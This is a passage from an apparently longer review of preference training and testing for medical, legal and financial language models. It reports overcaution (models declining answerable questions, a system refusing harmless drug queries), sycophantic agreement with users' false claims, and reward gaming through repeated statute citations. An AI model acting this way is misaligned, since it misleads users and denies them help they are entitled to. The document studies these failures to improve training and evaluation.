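Preference data can teach a model to agree with the user in two ways. First, people may prefer answers that agree with them, especially when they wrote the question themselves. Second, most of what users say is probably true, so the better answer usually agrees with them, and a model trained on even perfectly fair judgements may learn that agreement itself earns the reward. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which models trained to predict human preferences rewarded agreement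 with the user.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this pattern in three public datasets. They used a language model to grade each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it, and to assess whether the claim was valid. Its ratings of inappropriate agreement matched those of human reviewers about 92% of the time.

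| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the site | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was modest and often strongest where the user was right, but there were worrying exceptions. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer's overall lead doubled from 7.8 to 16.3 percentage points when the stakes were high. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, it led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. The instructions and the choice of judges therefore seem to matter a good deal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these labels, so their results show the preferences in the data, not what a model would learn from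 them.

The team trained a small Llama model with GRPO on rubrics. For each of 20 values, such as empathy or supportiveness, one rubric rewarded the value and another rewarded its opposite. A language model wrote the rubrics without any mention of sycophancy, yet the social harmony rubric included an instruction for the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10. The team had picked values likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and 20 randomly chosen values gave mixed results. Medical rubrics often include empathy, so they should state that an empathetic answer can still correct the patient.

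Giving the model information about the user had a larger effect than the rubrics. Placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models, and by 21 points in GPT-4o Mini. A medical chatbot that stores information about its patients could have the same problem.

### False medical premises, and whether experts help

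Models can accept false medical premises. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which language models complied with illogical medical requests, and other work in which many models gave in as soon as a user objected to their medical answer. Models were more likely to give in when fabricated sources accompanied the question, but less likely when the sources appeared after the model had answered. *The Patient Is Always Right?* cites tests in which up to 80% of answers about a toxic substance contained no sign that anything was wrong.

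A wrong answer to a question with a false premise may reflect sycophancy or just a lack of knowledge. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) uses a judge to check whether a wrong answer adopts the user's claim, regardless of how polite or agreeable the wording is. A developer can also ask the same question without the claim. If the model answers correctly only when the claim is removed, the claim caused the error.

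No one appears to have tested whether expert labels reduce sycophancy. There is good reason to expect some benefit, because a geriatrician knows that the daughter's premise is false and has no stake in being agreed with. A first test could use the ClinAlign data, in which physicians relabelled medical questions from Chatbot Arena and often disagreed with the users' votes. It would take little work to count how often each group chose the more agreeable answer.

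Experts cannot remove the second cause, however, because even flawless labels will link agreement with reward if nearly all the questions contain true premises. The training set needs questions with false premises, in which the preferred answer corrects the user and the rejected one accepts the premise. It also needs matching questions with true premises, such as one from a daughter asking whether her mother's fever and pain on passing urine need treatment, so that the model doesn't learn to contradict everyone.

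## Adapting the procedure to law and finance

DPO and GRPO work the same way on legal and financial answers as on medical ones, but the expert feedback is different. A legal answer can be right in one state and wrong in another, and a financial forecast can turn out wrong even when the reasoning was good.

### What makes one legal answer better than another

*From Query to Counsel* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a question from a Chinese parent who drove drunk in 2011 and wants to know whether this will keep their child out of an aviation school. China made drunk driving a crime on 1 May 2011, and the law does not apply to earlier acts. The parent's offence came before that date, so an answer that quoted the current criminal code and assumed a criminal record would be wrong, even though it was fluent and properly sourced.

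Prompts for legal preference pairs need a place and a date. Without them, two lawyers may choose different answers because each has a different law in mind, and this will appear in the data as disagreement. When a legislature changes a rule, the preferred answer may become the one to reject, so developers should record which provisions each pair relies on. They can also ask the same question with dates before and after the change and reverse the preference, which teaches the model that the date matters.

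Rewards based on an answer key have the same weakness. Lu and colleagues checked 500 test questions from LawBench, a widely used Chinese legal benchmark, and found legal or factual errors in 340 of the reference answers.

The sources an answer cites must also exist and be in force. A program can look up a citation, which makes this an attractive reward, but *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) shows how a model can exploit it. The reward counted every mention of a statute. In a hypothetical answer that cites four real statutes and one fake, 80% of the citations are real. Mentioning one of the real statutes five more times raises this to 90% without removing the fake. A model trained with ordinary GRPO earned a higher citation reward than one trained with the paper's own method, but did worse on the legal task. Counting each statute once would prevent a model from raising its reward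 through repetition, though someone still has to judge whether the statute supports the point.

Lawyers are also trained to argue for a client. In a dispute over unpaid rent, the tenant's lawyer and the landlord's lawyer should write opposing letters, and both can be excellent. An expert's preference between them may only show which side the expert sympathised with. It is better to compare two letters written for the same client, and to include pairs for both sides. The court's verdict is a poor reward signal for this kind of work because a well-argued case can still lose.

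Even so, *LexReward* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning in law relies almost entirely on final answers that a program can check, such as the charge, the statute or the sum of money. Its developers instead trained a reward model to score several qualities of legal writing. GRPO with this reward beat SFT on every quality. The largest average gain was 6.04 points, for how well answers covered the legal elements of a case. Some narrower tasks allow exact checks. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for example, uses a formal verifier to score a model that translates statutes into computer code.

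### Training a judge of legal answers

In September 2026, Franzone and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of SFT and DPO on legal data. They trained models to choose the better of two answers. Such a model could supply the reward for GRPO or select the best of several drafts. It was not trained to give legal advice, and the researchers did not test whether it writes better answers.

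The legal preference pairs came from 100 expert-written questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia. Each question had six sets of ten passages, three of which included the passage that answers it. Four language models answered the question from each set, and a fifth labelled their answers. When the set contained the answer, an attempt was preferred to a refusal, and two attempts were ranked by their labels for support in the passages, then correctness, then completeness. When the set did not contain the answer, a refusal was preferred to any attempt. This produced 1,220 pairs, of which 940 were used for training. Adding 1,600 general pairs from an existing dataset brought the training set to 2,540 pairs.

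To test a model, the researchers checked whether it gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for Ministral-8B:

| Test | Before training | SFT on preferred answers | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (373 pairs) | 56.8% | 60.3% | 72.7% |
| Victorian criminal law (156 pairs) | 56.4% | 58.3% | 91.7% |

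SFT added 3.5 and 1.9 percentage points, and DPO added 15.9 and 35.3. Much of this difference comes from the task, because the test measures almost exactly what DPO optimises and SFT does not. The result is good evidence that a judge needs to learn from comparisons, but it doesn't mean that DPO would improve a model's own legal advice nearly as much. The team also used the settings that had worked best for DPO to train with SFT, including a learning rate that might not have suited SFT.

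The 91.7% needs particular caution. In the original pairs, refusals averaged about 11 tokens and the answers they were compared with about 100, so a model could choose between them by length. To prevent this, the researchers had Ministral-8B rewrite the short answers in both the training and the test pairs. Where the passages did contain the answer, this replaced a needless refusal with a confident answer written without using the passages. As a result, when a legal pair still includes a refusal, the refusal is nearly always the preferred answer, so a model could get such pairs right by choosing the refusal without reading the passages.

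The general test still includes needless refusals, and its evidence is more convincing. On refusal pairs, DPO raised accuracy from 74% to 93% where the passages were sufficient and from 30% to 78% where they were not, though there were only about 50 pairs of each kind.

The model probably learned little criminal law. Of the 940 legal training pairs, 715 were originally about whether to answer, and only 80 depended on correctness or completeness. The results on American law are consistent with this. On yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, with the statute supplied, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%, largely because the untrained model had almost always chosen "yes". On 117 bar-exam questions, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 60.7%, which could be chance. Two Qwen models gained less than three percentage points on either test.

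No lawyers checked the labels. Three other language models relabelled the answers, and about 92% of the preferences stayed the same, but models can make the same legal mistakes. Other projects show that experts can be more involved. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a separate project that shares its name with Franzone and colleagues' benchmark, legal annotators wrote the rubrics and a person checked every pair. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences on 30 legal tasks.

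### Approved answers and deliberate flaws

Lawyers played a larger part in JurisCQAD, a dataset that Lu and colleagues released in April 2026. It contains 43,126 questions from Chinese legal advice forums, each with an approved answer and a flawed one. A language model helped write the approved answers, and legal professionals on the research team checked them. The team produced the flawed answers by prompting a model for plausible responses with a mild fault, such as a wrong legal reference or a gap in the reasoning.

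The instructions also banned invented statute numbers. This made the flawed answers harder to spot, but it also means the training data contains no answers rejected for citing a fabricated statute. Approved answers are about 36% longer than flawed ones (265 tokens against 195), so a model could learn to write longer answers instead of reasoning better. It is also hard to judge how much checking the reviewers did, because the paper does not report how long they spent. Reviewing all 86,000 or so answers at one minute each would take more than 1,400 hours.

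DPO on these pairs raised the ROUGE-L score of a 3-billion-parameter model from 21.7 to 26.2, and that of a 14-billion-parameter model by 5.6 points. ROUGE-L measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer, so changing "liable" to "not liable" would barely affect the score. Lu and colleagues did not run SFT on the approved answers alone, so it is unclear whether the flawed answers helped.

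Human raters gave some outputs 4.14 for legal soundness, compared with 3.54 for GPT-4o. But the 4.14 was for a larger system, in which several copies of the trained model look up statutes and revise drafts. The paper doesn't report how many raters there were or whether they were lawyers.

The drunk-driving question shows why that matters. The system told the parent that the offence would not affect the child's application. GPT-4o wrote that it might have a limited effect, because the parent had received an administrative penalty but had no criminal record. Lu and colleagues consider the firmer answer better. However, an aviation school may look at more than criminal records, and their own analysis of the question lists the schools' screening standards as an open issue. A practising lawyer might well have preferred the more cautious answer.

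### Teaching a model to decline

A model can also be too cautious. In *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (March 2026), Maniyar, Singh and Reddy gave a Llama model with 1 billion parameters questions about Australian court judgments, each with a passage of text, and told it to decline if the passage was insufficient. It declined more than half the time even when the passage contained the answer. Without that instruction, it answered those questions but no longer declined reliably when given the wrong passage.

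The researchers used DPO to teach both behaviours. Each of 1,918 questions appeared twice in the training data. With the right passage, the preferred response was the reference answer and the rejected one was a fixed sentence declining to answer. With a passage from an unrelated document, the preference was reversed. They then tested the model on 150 other questions:

| Passage supplied | Declined before DPO | Declined after DPO |
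|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | 53.2% | 1.5% |
| From an unrelated document | 87.3% | 99.3% |

Testing both cases rules out that the model simply learned to decline more often. But a random passage is easy to recognise as irrelevant. In Franzone and colleagues' experiments, models correctly declined 95% of the time with random passages but only about 74% of the time with passages that a search had found on a similar topic. A legal assistant that searches for its sources will mostly encounter these harder passages. Training pairs would therefore be more useful if they supplied the equivalent statute from another state, or the right statute as it stood before an amendment.

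Maniyar and colleagues did not compare DPO with SFT. SFT might have been enough, since the preferred responses alone show when to answer and when to decline. No lawyers judged the outputs. The researchers instead measured similarity to the reference answers. It rose from 0.853 to 0.907, but some of that rise must come from the model replacing refusals with answers. EvidenceRL's bar-exam results also relied on automatic judging.

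### Finance: expert opinion and market outcomes

There is less evidence for finance than for law. Three finance studies used DPO with a reasonably clear signal, but none had financial analysts compare two pieces of advice.

The most direct use of expert labels is in sentiment analysis, which sorts financial news into positive, negative and neutral. *FinDPO* (Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic, 2025) trained Llama-3-8B on 80% of 32,970 labelled texts and tested it on the rest. The preferred answer was the correct label, and the rejected answer was the model's own wrong answer or, if the model had been right, a random wrong label. DPO reached an average F1 score of 0.846, against 0.771 for SFT on the same base model. The gain was smaller on news sentences labelled by 16 people with backgrounds in finance and business, where the score rose from 0.829 to 0.865. Most of the overall gain came from articles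 labelled by a GPT model, where the score rose from 0.708 to 0.833.

After DPO, the model assigned a probability of 1.0 to every label it chose, so the researchers had to use temperature scaling before they could rank companies by strength of sentiment. They then simulated trading on news from 2015 to 2021 and reported a return of 67% a year after trading costs. That return is weak evidence of DPO's effect, because the simulation did not include the SFT version. The model may also have learned from text written after the events it was trading on, because Llama 3 dates from 2024.

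In finance, later market returns also provide a signal that needs no expert. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, compared this signal with analysts' opinions in 8,868 reports on companies. Analysts were bullish in 72% of the reports and bearish in only 0.3%. Hu and Zhao then measured each share's return over the next 60 trading days, adjusted for overall market movements. They labelled the top 30% of each year's returns bullish, the bottom 30% bearish and the rest neutral.

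The analysts' ratings matched these labels 33.1% of the time, compared with about 32.7% expected from ratings assigned at random in the same proportions. This is a harsh test, since an analyst who recommends a share isn't promising that it will be among the top 30% within three months. But a model trained to prefer these analysts' ratings would learn their optimism and almost nothing about how shares would perform over the next 60 days.

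Hu and Zhao therefore used DPO with preferred answers that matched the actual outcome and rejected answers that followed the analyst's view. To produce the preferred answers, they gave a model the outcome and had it write reasoning that led to it.

| Model | Full report, no training | Opinionated sentences removed, no training | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 33.1% | 33.8% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.4% | 34.9% | 37.1% |
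| Qwen3-8B | 33.1% | 36.5% | 38.2% |

DPO improved all three models, but always answering "neutral" would have been right 40% of the time. The preferred reasoning may also be unreliable, because a model was given the result and then wrote the reasoning to justify it.

Noisy outcomes are a particular problem for preference training. Suppose the better of two analyses turns out right only 55% of the time when they disagree. If the outcome decides which is preferred, 45% of those pairs will have the wrong label. DPO can also exaggerate this slight edge, as it can with a split vote between experts. With β at 0.1, the odds of the favoured answer rise about sevenfold. A higher β would limit this, as would judging each analysis on several outcomes instead of one.

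Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Preference Optimization for Financial Time Series Advisory*, tried to reward good reasoning as well as correct forecasts. Their 4-billion-parameter model reads a chart of a share's price over 20 trading days and writes advice for the next five. A judging model, given the actual outcome, ranked several versions of the advice, and the best and worst became a preference pair. They trained the model on data from 2013 to 2016 for five large technology companies and tested it on data from 2017. On the 235 test cases where the price moved by at least 1%, the model predicted the direction correctly 53.3% of the time after SFT and 57.9% after DPO.

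The price rose in 68.1% of those cases, so always predicting a rise would have done better. In the detailed results, the DPO model predicted a rise in 72.0% of the cases where the price rose and 72.3% of those where it fell. It therefore could not tell the two apart, and its accuracy improved because it predicted rises more often in a year when most prices rose.

Cui and colleagues say they aimed to improve advice rather than beat the market, and that hindsight lets the judge distinguish sound analysis from lucky guesses. But if the judge is told that the price fell, it will probably rate a pessimistic argument higher, whatever its quality. Analysts could instead rank the reasoning before anyone knows the outcome, and the developer could keep the market result as a separate score. The test period should include a falling market, so that a model can't score well just by producing optimistic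 analysis.

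## Testing the trained model before it is used

A year of rising share prices made Cui and colleagues' financial model look better than it was, and a medical test can just as easily overstate how good a model is. Suppose a developer has an SFT model that advises nursing homes and a DPO version of it. The developer needs to find out whether the DPO version gives better advice, and whether any group of patients would be worse off with it.

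### What to compare

The DPO model has had more computing and seen more answers than the SFT model, which is the obvious baseline, so a fair test also needs a control. To make one, the developer continues SFT on the same SFT model, using the preferred answers from the DPO pairs, until the extra training has used as much computing as DPO did. The developer should also make as many attempts at finding good settings for the control as for DPO, and keep its best checkpoint. If the control does as well as the DPO model, the preferred answers helped but the rejected ones added nothing.

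Results also vary between training runs with identical settings, so three runs of each method are a sensible minimum. If two DPO runs differ from each other by more than DPO differs from the control, the difference between the methods is weak evidence that one is better.

Test cases should come from patients whose records weren't used in training, preferably from later months or another hospital. The test must also give the model the whole case. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, tested their company's system of cooperating AI agents on 525 clinician conversations, 115 of which included a follow-up question. Standard test software passed on only the last message, so a request for a table of permitted foods, for example, reached the system without the name of the diet. Passing on the whole conversation raised the score from 61.0 to 66.0 without any change to the system, a larger gain than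 many that developers credit to preference training.

### Who judges, and what they see

Clinicians who labelled the training pairs should not judge the trained model, because a good score might only mean that it has learned their tastes. Outside reviewers are also better than co-authors, who did the blinded review in the infertility study. The two reviewers in that study differed so much that at least three reviewers are needed.

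Software should remove the models' names, put all answers into the same layout and shuffle their order. Reviewers may still recognise a model by its style, so the developer should ask them afterwards to guess which model wrote each answer. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

Length is harder to control for. The developer can give both models the same length limit and report the win rate among pairs of answers whose lengths differ by less than, say, 20%. The result without these restrictions still matters, since a shorter answer may be a real improvement.

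A win rate reveals little about harm, so reviewers should also grade each error by what could happen if someone acted on the answer. The examples here are invented:

| Grade | Possible consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Confusion or inconvenience | Uses a term the family won't understand |
| Moderate | Unnecessary treatment, or a delay without lasting harm | Recommends antibiotics for the resident with no symptoms |
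| Severe | Lasting injury or death | Advises waiting a week when the resident has a fever and low blood pressure |

Two clinicians should grade the errors independently, and a third should settle disagreements. The developer should report the errors in each grade separately, because an average could hide a few severe errors if the model made fewer minor ones.

The developer should choose the patient groups to check before seeing any results. For a model that advises on urine cultures, these would include pregnant women and people with recent kidney transplants. Such patients are rare in ordinary samples, so the test needs extra cases from each group.

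### How many cases

If reviewers prefer the DPO version in a share p of n comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 55 wins in 100 comparisons, this is 9.8 percentage points, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 65%. To plan a test, the developer can instead calculate how many comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference from 50% at the usual 5% significance level:

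n = [ (0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 70% | about 50 |

These figures are for one main outcome and no ties. If reviewers call 30% of pairs a tie, the developer needs about 1,120 cases to get 780 decisions. If the developer tests five main outcomes, each at the 1% level as Savage and colleagues did, the number of decisions needed rises from 780 to about 1,170.

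The numbers also refer to separate cases. Two reviewers who judge the same 100 cases produce 200 verdicts, but if their verdicts have a correlation of 0.4, the 200 carry about as much information as 143 independent verdicts (200/1.4).

This much testing is affordable. At five minutes per comparison and the $24 an hour that the ClinAlign team paid, 780 comparisons take 65 hours and cost $1,560 per reviewer. But a patient group that makes up a tenth of those cases gets only 78 comparisons, so the margin of error for that group is 11 percentage points.

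For tasks with an answer key, the comparison depends on the cases that only one of the two models gets right. Suppose that in 500 cases the DPO version corrects 40 of the SFT model's errors but makes 25 new ones. It is three points more accurate, but the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of their sum is 15/√65, or 1.86, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 20 corrections and five new errors, the gain is still three points, but the result is 15/√25, or 3, which is strong evidence. Developers should therefore publish both counts.

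Testing for severe errors requires the largest samples. A model that makes a severe error in 3% of cases still has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 cases without one (0.97¹⁰⁰). Finding no severe errors in n cases therefore rules out only rates above roughly 3/n. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 cases without a severe error.

Small tests can make a change look like an improvement when it actually makes the system worse. One of Cruz and Rey-Blanco's changes appeared to raise their system's score by 3.4 points on 50 cases but lowered it by 2.5 on all 525. Another appeared to raise the score by 3.1 points after 128 cases but had lowered it by 1.65 by the end.

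### HealthBench Professional

A public benchmark lets a developer compare a model with others before paying reviewers. OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in 2026 as a more clinical successor to HealthBench. It contains 525 cases selected from 15,079 conversations written by physicians in 50 countries. The cases cover advice on care, documentation and medical research, and some are deliberate attempts to make the model fail. Physicians wrote a rubric for each case, and GPT-5.4 checks which criteria an answer meets.

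Because longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. Every 500 characters above that cost 1.47 points out of 100, and every 500 below it add the same amount. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Unadjusted score | Average length (characters) | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
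| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.8 | 3,389 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.4 | 3,618 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 |

On the original HealthBench, the length penalty is 2.99 points per 500 characters, which is enough to change how models rank. GPT-5.5 scores higher than GPT-6 Astra without the penalty (58.4 against 56.9) but lower with it (56.5 against 58.3). The 10,890-character reply about a baby's fever, written by a model trained on summed rubric points, would lose 53 points. But the penalty applies equally to padding and useful detail, and it rewards a short answer even if the answer omits a warning.

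Cruz and Rey-Blanco, citing OpenAI's original paper, report that physicians' own answers scored 43.7. Doctors leave out much that a rubric rewards, so this score doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra is a better clinician. Scores for finished products also don't isolate the effect of preference training.

An open evaluation project, *InclusionMed* (2026), ran the benchmark independently in November, eight times per case, and sorted the cases by type. These are some of the results:

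| Model | Internal medicine | Psychiatry | Patient communication | Clinical decisions | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0 | 70.2 | 82.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.8 | 45.4 | 68.4 | 57.5 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 49.5 | 30.0 | 61.4 | 51.2 | 21.0 |
| Median of ten models | 58.2 | 49.4 | 69.1 | 55.5 | 48.8 |

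Claude Fable 5.1 is four points behind GPT-6 Astra in internal medicine but 25 behind in psychiatry, which a single average would hide. All ten models also did worse at planning treatment than at assessment and diagnosis. However, differences of a few points mean little in small categories such as patient communication, which has only 32 tasks across the five benchmarks that *InclusionMed* uses.

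GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in all six named specialties. OpenAI made the benchmark, the grading model and GPT-6 Astra, so it would be useful to have another company's model grade the same answers. Cruz and Rey-Blanco did this for one version of their Gemini-based system, which scored 61.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 67.7 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Ten German physicians and nine grading models

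The German study *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, July 2026) measured how far language-model graders can be trusted. It took 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Five language models answered each question. Physicians then marked the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to decide. All ten physicians marked the answers to a core set of 200 questions, and nine language models marked the answers to all 3,800.

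On the core set, the researchers compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, and each grading model with the majority of all ten:

| Grader | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Average physician | 88.3% | 0.709 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8% | 0.694 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 84.5% | 0.616 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.0% | 0.541 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.2% | 0.327 |

The best grading model was nearly as close to the consensus as a typical physician was. A vote among five models was no better than Gemini 3 Flash alone (both had a kappa of 0.69). The study used flashcards, which have short reference answers that the physicians could see while marking. It did not test the harder task of judging whether advice to a frail patient is safe.

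Five models graded their own answers, and four of them were more lenient than models from other families grading the same answers, by 8 to 16 percentage points. Graders were also more lenient towards another model from their own family in five of six comparisons, by 4 to 12 points. The calculation does not adjust for each grader's general leniency, so part of these gaps may come from graders being lenient towards all models.

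This favouritism need not distort a comparison between an SFT model and its DPO version, since both come from the same family. But it can if preference training has moved the DPO version towards the grader's style, as may have happened with Savage and colleagues' summaries. The test grader should therefore come from a different family from the model that graded or wrote the training data.

The physicians abstained more often as questions got harder, with the median rate rising from 2.7% of answers in the easiest group to 13.7% in the hardest. Seven of the nine grading models abstained on at most 0.51% of answers overall, and the two that agreed best with the physicians never abstained. The two that abstained most were the least accurate, and they abstained about as often on easy questions as on hard ones.

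A developer therefore can't rely on a grader to pass hard cases to a doctor. One alternative is to run two graders from different model families and have clinicians mark every case on which the graders disagree, plus a random sample of the rest in case both graders are wrong.

Random grading errors make a real difference between two models look smaller but do not reverse it. If doctors would prefer the DPO version 60% of the time and a grader matches their choice in 88% of pairs, the measured win rate is about 57.6% (0.60 × 0.88 + 0.40 × 0.12). The developer needs about 340 comparisons instead of 190 to detect the difference, which adds little expense with an automatic grader. If the grader favours one model's style, adding more cases does not reduce that bias.

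### From good answers to healthier patients

HealthBench Professional scores only text, so it doesn't measure whether patients get better or worse, or whether doctors ignore good advice or follow bad advice. It also covers a narrow part of the world's medicine. Of the 1,034 tasks in the five benchmarks that *InclusionMed* uses, 93% are in English, and 318 of the 338 with an identifiable location are in the United States. None of the five mainly tests help for patients and the public. A nursing home in another country would need to test the model on its own cases.

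Studies in working clinics come closer to measuring benefit. HIT Consultant (2026), a trade publication, reports that an assistant built on OpenAI's models reduced diagnostic and treatment errors in a live study with Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya. Because the study tested the assistant as a whole, it does not show whether preference training contributed to the reduction.

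No prospective trial appears to have isolated the effect of preference training. Such a trial would randomly assign patients or clinics to the SFT model or its preference-trained version, keep everything else the same, and compare patient outcomes. Nobody has run one, probably because it would need so many patients. If preference training cut serious treatment errors from 5% of patients to 4%, a trial would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it randomised whole clinics. An easier first step is to have both versions draft advice on live cases, keep the drafts hidden until the outcomes are known, and then have clinicians grade them.

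### Retesting after every update

Developers retrain medical models when guidelines change, new preference pairs arrive or a better base model appears. A change that improves one part of a system can make another part worse. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system checks drugs against the patient's condition before it writes a prescription or a leaflet. When they extended this check to every kind of request, the score on a 50-case test fell by 13.8 points because the system began refusing harmless questions that mentioned a drug. Retraining on preferences can cause the same kind of problem, as it did in Yuan's financial model.

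Each update therefore needs the whole test again, including the patient groups. A developer needs about 2,000 cases to show that a new version is at most two percentage points less accurate than the old one, assuming one version is right and the other wrong on 10% of them. Some cases should be new each time, so that the developer doesn't choose updates that merely suit the test. The developer must also check the test software. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing them because it had set up the evaluation wrongly.

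In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device get approval for future updates in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*. In non-binding guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan describe the changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol should cover the data, the retraining, the performance tests and how updates reach users. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

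Such a plan could cover retraining the nursing-home model each year on new pairs of the same kind, provided the maker had set the tests and pass marks in advance. Offering the model to patients' families instead of clinicians would change its intended use, which would normally require a new submission.

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. AI that is part of a medical device is high-risk if the device needs an outside body's approval. As of December 2026, the high-risk duties do not yet apply to these devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies them from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028.

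The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires clinical evaluation based on sufficient clinical evidence, as Philipp and colleagues note. Makers of devices that need outside approval must also tell the certifying body about substantial changes before releasing those changes.
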